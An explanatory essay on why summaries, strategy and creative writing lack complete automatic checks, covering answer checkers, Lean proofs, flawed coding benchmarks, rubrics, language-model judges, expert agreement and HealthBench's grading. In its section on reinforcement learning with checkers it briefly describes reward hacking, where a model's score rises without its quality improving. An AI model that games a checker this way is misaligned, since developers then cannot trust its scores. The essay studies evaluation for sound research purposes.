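# Checking open-ended AI work: why summaries, strategy and creative writing have no complete automatic test, and what partial checks can show

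## What would a complete automatic check be?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, write summaries, proofs, software, business plans and short stories. Their developers need to judge the quality of a very large number of these outputs, both for evaluation (measuring how well a model does, usually on a published set of tasks called a benchmark) and for training (adjusting the model so that good outputs become more likely). Human readers are too slow and expensive for that volume, so developers use programs for as much of the checking as possible.

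A complete check is an automatic procedure that accepts every good output and rejects every bad one. A partial check tests a single condition that a good output must meet. Failing it counts against the output, but an output that passes may still be bad in ways the check doesn't test. Hardly any task has a complete check, and even the checks that come closest have gaps.

### Sums, proofs and programs

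Arithmetic comes about as close as any task to having a complete automatic check. If a model is asked for 17 × 23, a program can compare its reply with 391. The program needs the right answer beforehand, and finding it can take as much work as the task itself. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking from scratch means doing the sum again. With an answer key, that work is done only once, and each later check takes almost no work.

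Comparison with the key can still go wrong because the same number can be written in different ways, such as "1/2" and "0.5". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one audit it cites, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Another audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct. But at least 99% of the mathematics answers these checkers accept are right. Comparing answers also leaves the working unchecked, which is a fault only if the task was to reason well.

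Formal proof is stricter. Lean is a widely used system for writing proofs in a language so exact that a program can verify every step. A small core of Lean, called the kernel, does the verifying. *What is the kernel?*, by ammkrn, explains that Lean's designers keep the kernel small so that users can trust a proof without having to trust the convenient software around it. Barring bugs, a proof that the kernel accepts establishes the formal statement. The kernel is as close to a complete check as engineering is likely to get, but only for the narrow question of whether a proof of a given statement is valid.

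Someone had to translate the ordinary problem into a Lean statement, and the kernel can't detect a mistranslation because it has no access to the original. The Lean Language Reference, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and even its strictest procedure leaves the meaning to a human reader. Lecture notes from MIT call this danger "specification risk".

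A formal benchmark can misstate the problems it is meant to test. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, scanned five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems. Their static checkers produced 4,833 findings. This total includes warnings and counts copies of the same problem separately, so it isn't an error rate, but 398 of the findings came with a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the theorem. Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, which can change the meaning of a textbook formula. Others come from omissions. One problem required a proof of an inequality and the cases in which equality holds, but the Lean version left out the cases, so a correct proof of that version solves only part of the original problem.

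Software tests are even looser. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. No practical set of tests covers every input, so a wrong program can pass. Tests can also fail a program that works. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a bug report and changes the code, and it succeeds only if all the hidden tests pass. Software engineers vetted every problem before release, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems the company audited. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name crashes on import. The company audited problems that a strong model kept failing,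 so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed problems still number about 82, or at least 16% of the 500.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests reject working solutions because they require details that the task never specified. Others cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers named this low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark.

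### What a pass is worth

Every good output meets a necessary condition, though bad ones may meet it too. Meeting a sufficient condition guarantees that the output is good. A complete check would have to test for a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, while a partial check tests for a necessary condition at best.

Suppose a city publishes a forty-page report on a trial of free buses, and a manager wants a summary of at most 200 words in three paragraphs. A programmer writes three checks, for the length, the format, and whether every number in the summary also appears in the report. A model writes 188 words in three paragraphs, reporting that passenger numbers on the trial routes rose by 31%, complaints fell, and the scheme cost £2.4 million. All of this is in the report. But the summary leaves out the finding on page 27 that most of the new passengers came from a railway line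 that had closed for repairs, which is why the report advises against extending the scheme. The summary passes all three checks, yet a manager who relies on it will probably do the opposite of what the report recommends.

That is a false accept, a bad output that a check passes. A false reject is a good output that a check fails. Suppose a second summary explains the railway closure but rounds 31% to "about 30%". The number 30 appears nowhere in the report, so the number check rejects the better summary. The programmer's rule about numbers is therefore a rule of thumb, not a necessary condition of a good summary. It was easy to code, and many checks in daily use are similar rules of thumb.

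In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often a passed check is misleading, using tasks with known answers. They use "one-sided verifiability" to mean that a failed check is solid evidence of an error, while a passed check shows only that no violation turned up. They tested two small language models on programming problems, logic puzzles and olympiad questions. The ranges below span the two models.

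| Task set | Partial check | Wrong answers that the check caught | Passing answers that were still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | public tests | 91.3–91.4% | 19.7–20.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | public tests | 88.0–89.2% | 24.0–25.9% |
| TACO (programming) | public tests | 82.5–87.9% | 64.5–66.8% |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | format and domain constraints | 34.8–56.2% | 73.0–77.5% |
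| OlympiadBench (olympiad questions) | the model's own search for errors | 8.8–12.5% | 44.4–46.3% |

A pass on TACO is far less reliable than a pass on CodeContests, even though the tests catch a similar share of the wrong programs on both, because TACO is harder for these models. The smaller model's figures imply that about 75% of its CodeContests answers were wrong, compared with about 94% on TACO. The reliability of a pass therefore depends on the share of outputs that are wrong as well as on the check. ZebraLogic is the closest example in the table to the bus summary. Its check confirms that an answer has the right shape, but about three quarters of the answers with the right shape are wrong.

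In these figures, Xu and colleagues treat every rejection by the tests and the constraint checks as correct by construction. The `get_annotation` case is a reason not to assume the same of every test suite.

### Rubrics, judges and agreement

Each task in the table has a right answer, but the bus summary doesn't, because many different summaries would be acceptable. For work like this, developers rely instead on graders who apply written criteria.

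A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with weights, against which a grader scores an output. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of some 40,000 medical and science questions. Each rubric has 7 to 20 items, each item carries a label (Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall), and an answer either meets an item or does not. For the bus report an Essential item might read "says that the railway closure explains most of the rise". That item would catch the misleading summary at once, but only because somebody read the report and thought of it. (Adding the ticks up into a single score brings difficulties of its own.)

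Deciding whether a text meets such an item requires reading it, and developers mostly give this task to a language model, called a judge. In the usual arrangements, which Cameron Wolfe describes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, the judge is instructed to score a single output, say from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison. Judges are useful because they can work without an answer key. But they have biases, including a preference for longer answers and for text they wrote themselves, and they can often reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with known answers. A rule-based checker had a false-reject rate of 10.4% and no false accepts, while a language-model judge had a false-reject rate of 16.2% and a false-accept rate of 33.6%.

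On MATH-500 one can at least count the judge's mistakes. Without an answer key, the usual test is whether the judge reaches the same verdicts as human experts, and the experts may not agree among themselves. Inter-rater agreement is how often independent graders reach the same verdict. Raw percentages flatter the graders, because two people tossing coins agree half the time, so researchers usually correct for chance. The best-known correction is Cohen's kappa, which *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives as

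$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. A kappa of 0.4 means that the graders have covered 40% of the distance between the two. If each grader passes half of all outputs, chance alone yields 50% agreement, and a kappa of 0.4 corresponds to agreeing on 70%. If each passes nine outputs in ten, chance yields 82%, and the same kappa of 0.4 requires about 89%. By a common convention values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair" and values from 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate", although *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study that uses these labels, concedes that they are arbitrary. And kappa measures agreement only. Two graders who share a blind spot will score well on it.

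Checks and judges are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, receives a reward, and is adjusted to get higher rewards. Developers had commonly taken the reward from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a recipe for training language models, replaced that second model with a verification function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. It named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Gunjal and colleagues point out that this amounts to a rubric with one item that a program can check.

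In the form of RLVR that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made popular, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, the checker marks each 1 or 0, and the update compares each mark with the group's average. If two answers out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25 (before rescaling by the spread of the marks), and the passing answers become more likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. A wrong answer that the checker accepts gets the same +0.75 as a correct one. Gupta and Joshi note that the procedure amplifies whatever the checker accepts, which can lead to reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality does not.

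Xu and colleagues tried a more cautious method that learns only from failures and does not treat a pass as evidence of correctness. Averaged over the five task sets, their smaller model solved 52.9% of problems at least once in sixteen tries, compared with 48.9% under a standard RLVR method. Across both models, the cautious method did better in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was the larger model on OlympiadBench, where the check was the model's own search for errors. The gains are modest and come from small models, but they suggest that training works less well when developers treat every pass as correct.

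### Why cheap checking matters

Wei states the connection as a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by quality. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI quoted in Willison (2025), similarly claims that verifiability is the most predictive feature of what a neural network can learn to do well, because it governs how far the system can practise. The pace of progress on checkable tasks fits these claims. Frontier models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, though it is hard to say what 80.3% means when about 30% of the tasks are broken.

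Wei observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have so far solved them. This part of his evidence is weaker than it looks, because he also says that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the solved benchmarks would include few hard-to-check tasks however well models did on them, and slow progress on those tasks is difficult to tell apart from unmeasured progress. The narrower claim that easy checking allows far more practice and measurement still holds.

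Much of what people want from these systems is hard to check. Wolfe lists creative writing and scientific reasoning among the applications that RLVR does not readily reach, and describes gains on hard-to-check tasks as less uniform. Wei's examples include an essay that may take longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet that anyone can propose in a sentence but that would take years to test. OpenAI responded to the faults in SWE-bench Verified by pointing to GDPval, a benchmark in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers judge each solution as a whole. The company calls that approach resource-intensive and increasingly necessary.

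## Why do open-ended tasks have no complete check?

An open-ended task is one that many different outputs could satisfy, such as writing a summary, a business plan or a short story. Several obstacles prevent a complete check of such a task. More labour or a more capable program could overcome some of them, but others would remain because the verdict depends on something that neither the text nor the request contains.

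### Many good answers and unlisted faults

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark for judging fiction, points out that a single writing prompt can lead to countless valid stories. No answer key could list them all. A complete check can still exist for a task with many valid answers. A theorem can have many proofs, and Lean's kernel can verify each of them because every valid proof follows the same exact rules. Fiction has no known set of rules that all good stories follow and all bad ones break.

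Student essays can also differ greatly in character and structure and still be equally good, according to Sadler's (2009) *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, a critique of how universities mark open-ended work. Sadler also describes open tasks that do have fixed rules. For example, students might invent their own method for solving a class of problems, and a teacher can test whether the method works, how efficient it is and how well it works on difficult cases. If nothing else matters, those tests cover everything that counts as quality for the task, however much the methods differ.

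Omissions are harder to detect. Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks for a review of the research on a blood-pressure drug and gets an accurate account of twelve trials, but the review leaves out a larger thirteenth trial that found kidney damage. Nothing in the review would reveal the omission. A check can catch it only if somebody has already listed the trials that matter. A careful reader can make such a list for a fixed source, such as the city's report on free buses, by going through its forty pages and writing down the findings. But nobody can be sure that a list is complete when the subject is open, as it is with research on a drug.

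There is also no complete list of the other faults that a piece of work can have. An accurate and complete summary could still name a whistleblower, for example. Sadler mentions a collection of more than 50 criteria for written work, assembled from published lists, that is still not exhaustive. The rubrics that teachers use for essays commonly contain 6 to 12. Any such rubric includes only some of the possible criteria, so it covers only the faults that its writer foresaw. A reader can also notice faults that aren't listed. A checklist therefore can't be a complete check, though a sufficiently good reader might still be one.

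### What the text alone can't settle

The request "summarise this report" leaves out who will read the summary and why. A manager deciding whether to extend the bus scheme needs to know about the railway closure, while an accountant auditing the £2.4 million needs a breakdown of the costs and may not need to know about the closure. The same summary can therefore be good for one and bad for the other. An automatic check that receives only the request and the summary has to return a single verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. No improvement to the check can fix this while the request leaves out the purpose. Stating the purpose helps, but few requests include everything that matters, such as what the manager already knows.

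Some qualities belong to a text as a whole. Suppose a company plans to win customers through low prices in one chapter of its strategy and to make every product by hand in another. Each chapter is sensible by itself, so a sentence-by-sentence check finds nothing wrong. A program could compare every sentence with every other one (a strategy of 400 sentences has 79,800 pairs), so the main obstacle to finding contradictions is the amount of computation. Pace and proportion are harder to check because they depend on the order and weight of everything in the text. The whole text contains all the evidence needed to judge them, but judging them well takes skill.

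Results can also come too late to be useful, as in Wei's example of a diet that takes years to test. With a strategy, even waiting may not settle the question. A company that enters a foreign market will know in five years how it went, but it will never see what would have happened if it had stayed at home, which it would need to know to judge whether the strategy was good. Researchers can make that comparison for a diet by putting one group of people on it and comparing them with another group. A Straits Times column, *How can we tell good AI from bad?*, considers the most troublesome cases to be those that are hard to judge and where mistakes have serious consequences. Its examples include a persuasive business plan that is full of holes, and structural calculations that look fine but lead to a building that collapses in the first storm.

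### Sadler's case against preset criteria

Experts may also apply criteria that they can't put into words. Sadler discusses this possibility in a paper that compares two ways of grading. In analytic grading, the teacher scores a piece of work on each criterion from a list fixed in advance, then combines the scores by a rule. In holistic grading, the teacher judges the work as a whole and gives reasons afterwards. Sadler argues that the two methods would give many pieces of work different grades even if nobody made a mistake.

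His evidence is six anomalies that he discussed with university teachers. Markers form an overall impression of a work while noticing particular strengths and flaws, rather than going through it once for each criterion. That impression can conflict with the scores. A marker may consider a work brilliant though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre though it does well on all of them. Many markers quietly adjust the scores until the total matches their impression. Sometimes they can't say what sets a work apart. Even when they can, the decisive feature may not be on the list of criteria, and they have promised students to use only that list. Criteria that looked distinct on paper overlap during marking, and different teachers use different lists for the same kind of work. Two markers may agree on the grade but disagree substantially about the separate criteria.

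Sadler proposes a strict test of whether a list of criteria is sufficient. Nobody should be able to find or invent an outstanding work that fails to excel on all the criteria, or a work that is strong on all of them but not of high quality. A list that passed this test would be a complete check if a program could score each criterion correctly.

The argument has gaps. Sadler reports anomalies that colleagues recognised in their own practice, but he doesn't count how often each occurs. He also observes that teachers trust their holistic judgements more than their totals, but that trust doesn't show that the judgements are accurate. A marker's impression could be a prejudice that the criteria were meant to restrain. *The complexity of grading student work* (2023) is more hopeful, arguing that teachers need to identify their tacit criteria and share them with one another so that grades vary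 less. This assumes that people can state tacit criteria if they try.

### Passing a concept between two models

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tried to measure how much of a concept can pass from one language model to another. In one example, a model called the transmitter gets a prompt describing the concept "joke ends with surprise" and labels a set of jokes yes or no. A second model, the receiver, gets the labelled jokes without the prompt and writes the rule it infers from them. The researchers then apply the original prompt and the inferred rule to new jokes and compare the two sets of labels. The main score is the mutual information between the two sets, which measures how much one reveals about the other and is zero if they are unrelated.

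A poor score could simply mean the prompt was badly worded, so the researchers first searched for a better one. They collected short fragments of instruction, combined them, and kept the fragments that improved the result. As a standard for success, they used planted rules that a program can verify, such as "this text contains at least one question mark", and measured how well the three best models passed those rules on.

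The experiment covered 1,270 concepts in eight domains, including humour, creative writing, peer review and news homepages. The researchers paired up 14 models with 1.2 billion to 73 billion parameters and plotted each concept's score against a measure of the models' general ability. The concepts fell into three groups: some already pass between models about as well as the planted rules do, others are still improving as models get stronger, and the remaining 65 have scores that level off below the standard. For each group, the researchers looked for published studies of how well people agree about the same or a similar concept. They counted agreement of 0.80 or more as high, 0.40 to 0.79 as moderate, and anything lower as low.

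| Group | Concepts | Example | Concepts with a human study | High agreement | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can pass it on now | 321 | joke ends with surprise | 185 | 13 | 98 | 74 |
| Still improving with stronger models | 884 | coherence of a story's world | 494 | 15 | 196 | 283 |
| Levels off too low | 65 | comic voice | 37 | 8 | 20 | 9 |

Spangher and colleagues report that people agree moderately or well on 76% of the concepts that models struggle to pass on. However, only 37 of the 65 concepts had a human study, so that figure amounts to 43% of the full set, and human agreement on the rest is unknown. Many of the studies also measured something only loosely related to the concept. For "balancing humor with pathos", the nearest match was a study in which people distinguished ordinary humour from dark humour in short videos.

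Even so, people clearly agree on some of the 65. Trained coders who marked parody in television scenes reached an agreement of 0.82. But the high figures come almost entirely from trained coders using a fixed codebook of written instructions. If written instructions help people agree on what counts as parody, at least part of the concept can be put into words for people, even if these models can't pass it to one another. The result therefore supports Sadler less than it seems to. It shows a limit of current language models, and according to the paper, such limits depend on who is communicating.

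The researchers tie the 65 concepts to identity and social groups, although that label fits only 23% of them. A further 15% depend on other things outside the text. One of the 65 is whether the target and intent of a satire are clear. In a study of 332 viewers that Spangher and colleagues cite, LaMarre and colleagues found that viewers' politics affected whether they took the comedian Stephen Colbert's satire as sincere. In a case like this, the difficulty is again partly that the reader is missing, since the same text means different things to different people.

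A transmitter can pass on a concept successfully even if its rule for that concept is wrong, because the receiver only has to recover the rule the transmitter actually used. For example, if the transmitter labels a story "coherent" whenever it is longer than average, a receiver that notices the length will score well. This may partly explain why models can pass on, or are getting better at passing on, many concepts that people disagree about. Across the first two rows of the table, human agreement is low for 53% of the concepts with a study, though more than a third of those low ratings come from a single study of fiction experts.

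About 95% of the concepts are in the first two groups, so models' inability to convey individual criteria looks like a smaller obstacle than feared. (The forecast for the 884 improving concepts is an extrapolation, and some could still level off.) But Sadler's most important claim is that a work can do well on every stated criterion and still not be good. The experiment doesn't test this claim because it conveys only one criterion at a time.

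### How reliable are the experts?

Peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers before publication, is a well-studied case of expert judgement. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010), the source of Spangher and colleagues' main figures on peer review, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Agreement between reviewers was low, with a mean kappa of 0.17. The mean intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between manuscripts rather than from reviewers and other noise, was 0.34. That figure may be too high, because the larger studies tended to find less agreement.

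Whole committees of reviewers also disagree, even after discussion. In 2014, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, split its reviewers at random into two committees and had both decide on the same 170 of its 1,678 submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the second committee rejected 49.5% of the papers that the first had accepted. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) puts the corresponding figure at 50.6%. Committees choosing at random would have rejected about 78% of the papers the other accepted, so the real ones did considerably better than chance. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

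Experts don't agree much more when they rate arguments. *Are LLMs Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, 2024) describes a collection of 304 short arguments that two postdoctoral researchers and a doctoral student scored on 15 dimensions, such as clarity, credibility and relevance, using a scale with only three points. Spangher and colleagues tabulate published figures for agreement between experts rating argument quality. In those figures, agreement between seven raters was at most 0.22 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, and the best-matched pair reached 0.35 to 0.39. Another study found a kappa of 0.14 to 0.20 for the quality of arguments in public comments on proposed regulations.

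Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since one reviewer may care more about originality and another about rigour. But experts also miss plain faults. Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent reviewers a fictitious manuscript with planted errors, and 68% of the 203 reviewers failed to notice that its conclusions didn't follow from its results. In a study by Inglis and colleagues (2013), even mathematicians disagreed about whether a proof was valid, though the 109 participants may have been applying different standards of rigour.

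People also often fail to tell whether a person wrote a text or whether a photograph has been altered. Spangher and colleagues list a study in which 108 raters tried to tell comments written by a bot from comments written by people and were right 49.6% of the time. In another, 707 viewers recognised manipulated photographs 66% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. These experiments show that a human reader's approval is itself a partial check and can let serious faults through, but none of them tested whether a careful reader would give up the right answer after reading a fluent wrong one.

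### Would better judges solve the problem?

As language models improve, a future judge could plausibly overcome several of the obstacles to a complete check. A better reader would notice more unlisted faults, recognise more omissions and follow the structure of a long text. The articulation study supports this, because the largest of its three groups consists of concepts that stronger models pass on more successfully, many of which concern the structure of a whole text.

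But even the most skilled judge can't know whether the bus summary is for the manager or the accountant if nobody has said, and can't observe how the company would have done at home. A better judge could usefully ask about the purpose and estimate the likely outcome, but an estimate can be wrong. There is also some evidence of a plateau. When Spangher and colleagues tried GPT-5.6, a model far stronger than the 14 in their main experiment, all 65 of the lagging concepts stayed below the standard. Giving the receiver 90 labelled texts instead of 30 didn't help either. However, this was one extra model on one kind of test, and a different training method might change the result.

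Better models also produce work that is harder to judge. The Straits Times says of AI in general that people give more capable systems more challenging tasks, which are often harder to evaluate. Even if the judge improves, the work it has to judge may improve at the same time.

Even if developers built a complete automatic judge, they would have trouble recognising it. Without an answer key, they could only compare its verdicts with those of experts. Two NeurIPS committees disagree on about half of the papers that either one accepts, so even a perfect judge would often disagree with at least one of them. A judge that was better than the experts could have the same agreement score as one that was worse. To tell them apart, developers would need other evidence, such as faults that experts acknowledge once someone points them out.

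### Does disagreement mean there is nothing to measure?

Although experts often disagree about quality, the NeurIPS committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, which suggests they were responding to something in common. This is evidence against the view that quality is only each reader's taste and that a complete check is missing because there is nothing to check.

Stronger evidence comes from experts who rank work without a list of criteria. Fein and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Teresa Amabile (1982), in which expert readers agreed closely when ranking creative prose and poetry. Spangher and colleagues list later studies that found similar agreement. In one, 13 experts rated the creativity of student writing, and the ratings of any two of them correlated at 0.66 to 0.79. In another, raters compared mathematical explanations in pairs and chose the better of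 the two. The rankings from one half of the raters correlated at 0.78 to 0.80 with those from the other half.

These figures seem to contradict the ones from peer review, but much of the difference comes from averaging. In one of the studies, ten poets rated the creativity of 205 poems, and their average rating had a reliability of 0.83. A standard formula, known as Spearman–Brown, relates the reliability of a single rater, $r_1$, to that of the average of $k$ raters:

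$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

If a single peer reviewer has the reliability of 0.34 that Bornmann and colleagues found, the formula gives 0.84 for the average of ten reviewers. So individual poets may be no more consistent than individual reviewers. Each rating contains a weak common signal and a lot of noise, and averaging removes much of the noise. Without a common signal, $r_1$ would be zero, and so would the reliability of the average of any number of raters. Averaging also raises reliability for grant applications. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) found a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review and 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of a panel.

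What raters' scores have in common isn't necessarily quality. Raters could share a prejudice, such as a liking for long words, and averaging their scores would preserve it along with anything else they share. Still, experts respond to something in the work that other experts also respond to, and they can do so without writing down what it is, so it goes too far to say that there is nothing to measure.

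Asking for reasons may even make a judge worse. Fein and colleagues trained language models to predict which of two stories Reddit readers had preferred. A model trained to give only its choice was right up to 78% of the time. When they trained models to write out their reasoning first, accuracy fell to 72%. The test measured only popularity with Reddit users, and the drop may be due to poor explanations in the training data, which another model had written. But the result fits what Sadler's markers told him, that the verdict can be more dependable than the reasons given for it.

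## How does a rubric become a score, and does the score match experts?

Rubric scoring starts from a list of possible reasons and adds up the ones that apply to reach a verdict, whereas the markers Sadler describes reached a verdict first and looked for reasons afterwards.

### From criteria to a number

Experts can write the criteria, but their time is scarce. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional work in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, has only 80 tasks, partly because it is hard to recruit people such as physicists with both a doctorate and industry experience. *PRBench* (2025) collects expert criteria for law and finance. Having a language model write the rubric, as Gunjal and colleagues did, is cheaper.

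A general criterion, such as "is factually accurate", can be applied to any answer, but the grader has to know the facts. A specific one, such as "says that the railway closure explains most of the rise", needs no outside knowledge but fits only one particular report. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds on 490 pairs of medical answers, each with a correct answer and one containing a known error. Under a general rubric, some language models were much better than others at scoring the correct answer higher. The most specific rubric narrowed this gap, and most of the benefit came from criteria that stated a medical fact. When the researchers deleted those criteria, the share of difficult pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%.

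Each criterion also has a weight. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and the grader's verdict $s_i$ is 1 when the answer meets the criterion and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, so meeting one lowers the score. The score's denominator is the sum of only the positive weights, so an answer with every listed merit and no listed fault scores 1.

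Suppose a parent writes that her two-year-old has had a fever since the morning. A chatbot tells her to give the child plenty to drink and children's paracetamol every four to six hours, says that a cold bath will bring the fever down, and advises going to hospital if the child becomes hard to wake or struggles to breathe. An invented rubric with five criteria might score this answer as follows.

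| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names signs that call for urgent help | +8 | yes | 8 |
| Asks about other symptoms, such as a rash | +5 | no | 0 |
| Suggests paracetamol or ibuprofen | +4 | yes | 4 |
| Advises plenty of fluids | +3 | yes | 3 |
| Recommends a cold bath | −4 | yes | −4 |

The points add up to 11 and the positive weights to 20, so the score is 11/20, or 0.55. If the answer said "every hour" instead of "every four to six hours", following it could poison the child, but all five verdicts and the score would stay the same.

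The score also depends on the weights, and would be 0.25 if the cold bath counted for −10 instead of −4. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical benchmark, criticises human-weighted rubrics because nothing explains why one item counts for more than another. A plain sum also lets several small merits make up for a serious gap. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, limits this problem by giving no credit to an answer that covers too few of them.

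### HealthBench and its physicians

The best-known rubric benchmark is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 and which contains 5,000 conversations about health. *ClinConsensus* reports that 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10, and OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets it. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many.

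OpenAI tested the grader on those 34. It collected 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts from 186 of the physicians, usually two on whether a given answer met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed these data in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* and report that GPT-4.1's verdicts had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians'. The F1 score for "met" combines how often the physicians agreed when the grader chose "met" with how often the grader chose "met" when the physicians did. Macro F1 is the average of that score and the equivalent score for "not met". The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them that often but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

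Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does, at least on the shared criteria. The comparison leaves out the other 48,500 or so criteria, which could be easier to judge because they are more specific.

The physicians themselves split on 22.5% of cases. Since they chose "met" so often, chance alone would produce agreement of about 65%, and the corresponding kappa is a little under 0.4. (Borgohain and Mariathas also quote a range of 55% to 75% for agreement between physicians, which is hard to square with the 22.5% unless it refers to F1.)

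Differences in how strict physicians are account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing information matters more. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out something relevant, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where medicine has no settled answer, they split on 13.4%, barely above that baseline. Each physician may have filled in the missing information differently, as could happen with the bus summary whose reader nobody had named. But missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and nearly all the rest is unexplained. No physician graded the same case twice, so some of it could be their own inconsistency.

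### Reliability and validity

These comparisons measure reliability, which is how much graders agree. This is different from validity, which *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014) takes to mean that a test measures what it is designed to measure. Two markers who grade an essay by counting its words will agree perfectly, but their grades don't measure the quality of its argument.

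It can be hard to judge reviewers' reliability from a single figure. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, pairs of physicians reviewed the criteria and gave the same verdict 93.7% of the time, yet kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was close to zero. Both physicians approved in 93.6% of cases, so reviewers approved about 97% of the time on average. Two people who approve 97% of items at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Another physician had already removed or corrected the bad criteria, so the reviewers had almost nothing to disagree about. Both figures are therefore weak evidence of how reliable the reviewers were.

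Farrow and colleagues tested validity more directly by adding errors to good answers and checking whether the scores fell. They took answers that OpenAI's model o3 had written to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert one error into a copy of each. That model worked from a list of 13 error types, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies, and was not given the rubric. Twelve clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs, and in 80.3% of their assessments, they judged that the error would have changed the diagnosis or the treatment.

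The most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, the original beat the damaged copy in a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 error types. With each tie counted as half a win, the original won 59.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors that rubrics missed most often, although clinicians unanimously agreed that these errors mattered. As in the paracetamol example, nobody writing a rubric can list every wrong dose an answer might contain.

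OpenAI has since released a successor, HealthBench Professional, based on clinicians' own conversations with chatbots. At least three physicians adjudicated every example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a set of teaching slides. This probably makes the criteria more dependable, but there are far fewer of them. Farrow and colleagues counted an average of 2.16 per question, compared with 11.45 in their HealthBench sample. They also found that HealthBench Professional's scores separated original answers from damaged ones hardly better than chance.

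They also tried two remedies. The first added a criterion for each type of error. It caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of wrong treatments, but it also flagged real studies as inventions, especially recent ones missing from the grader's training data. The second searched the web for evidence on each claim in an answer. Among pairs that the rubric had scored equally, it flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, but nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been correct.

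The 59.9% figure shows that a model could get worse in medically important ways without losing points. It isn't HealthBench's error rate in ordinary use, because planted errors aren't a random sample of the mistakes models make.

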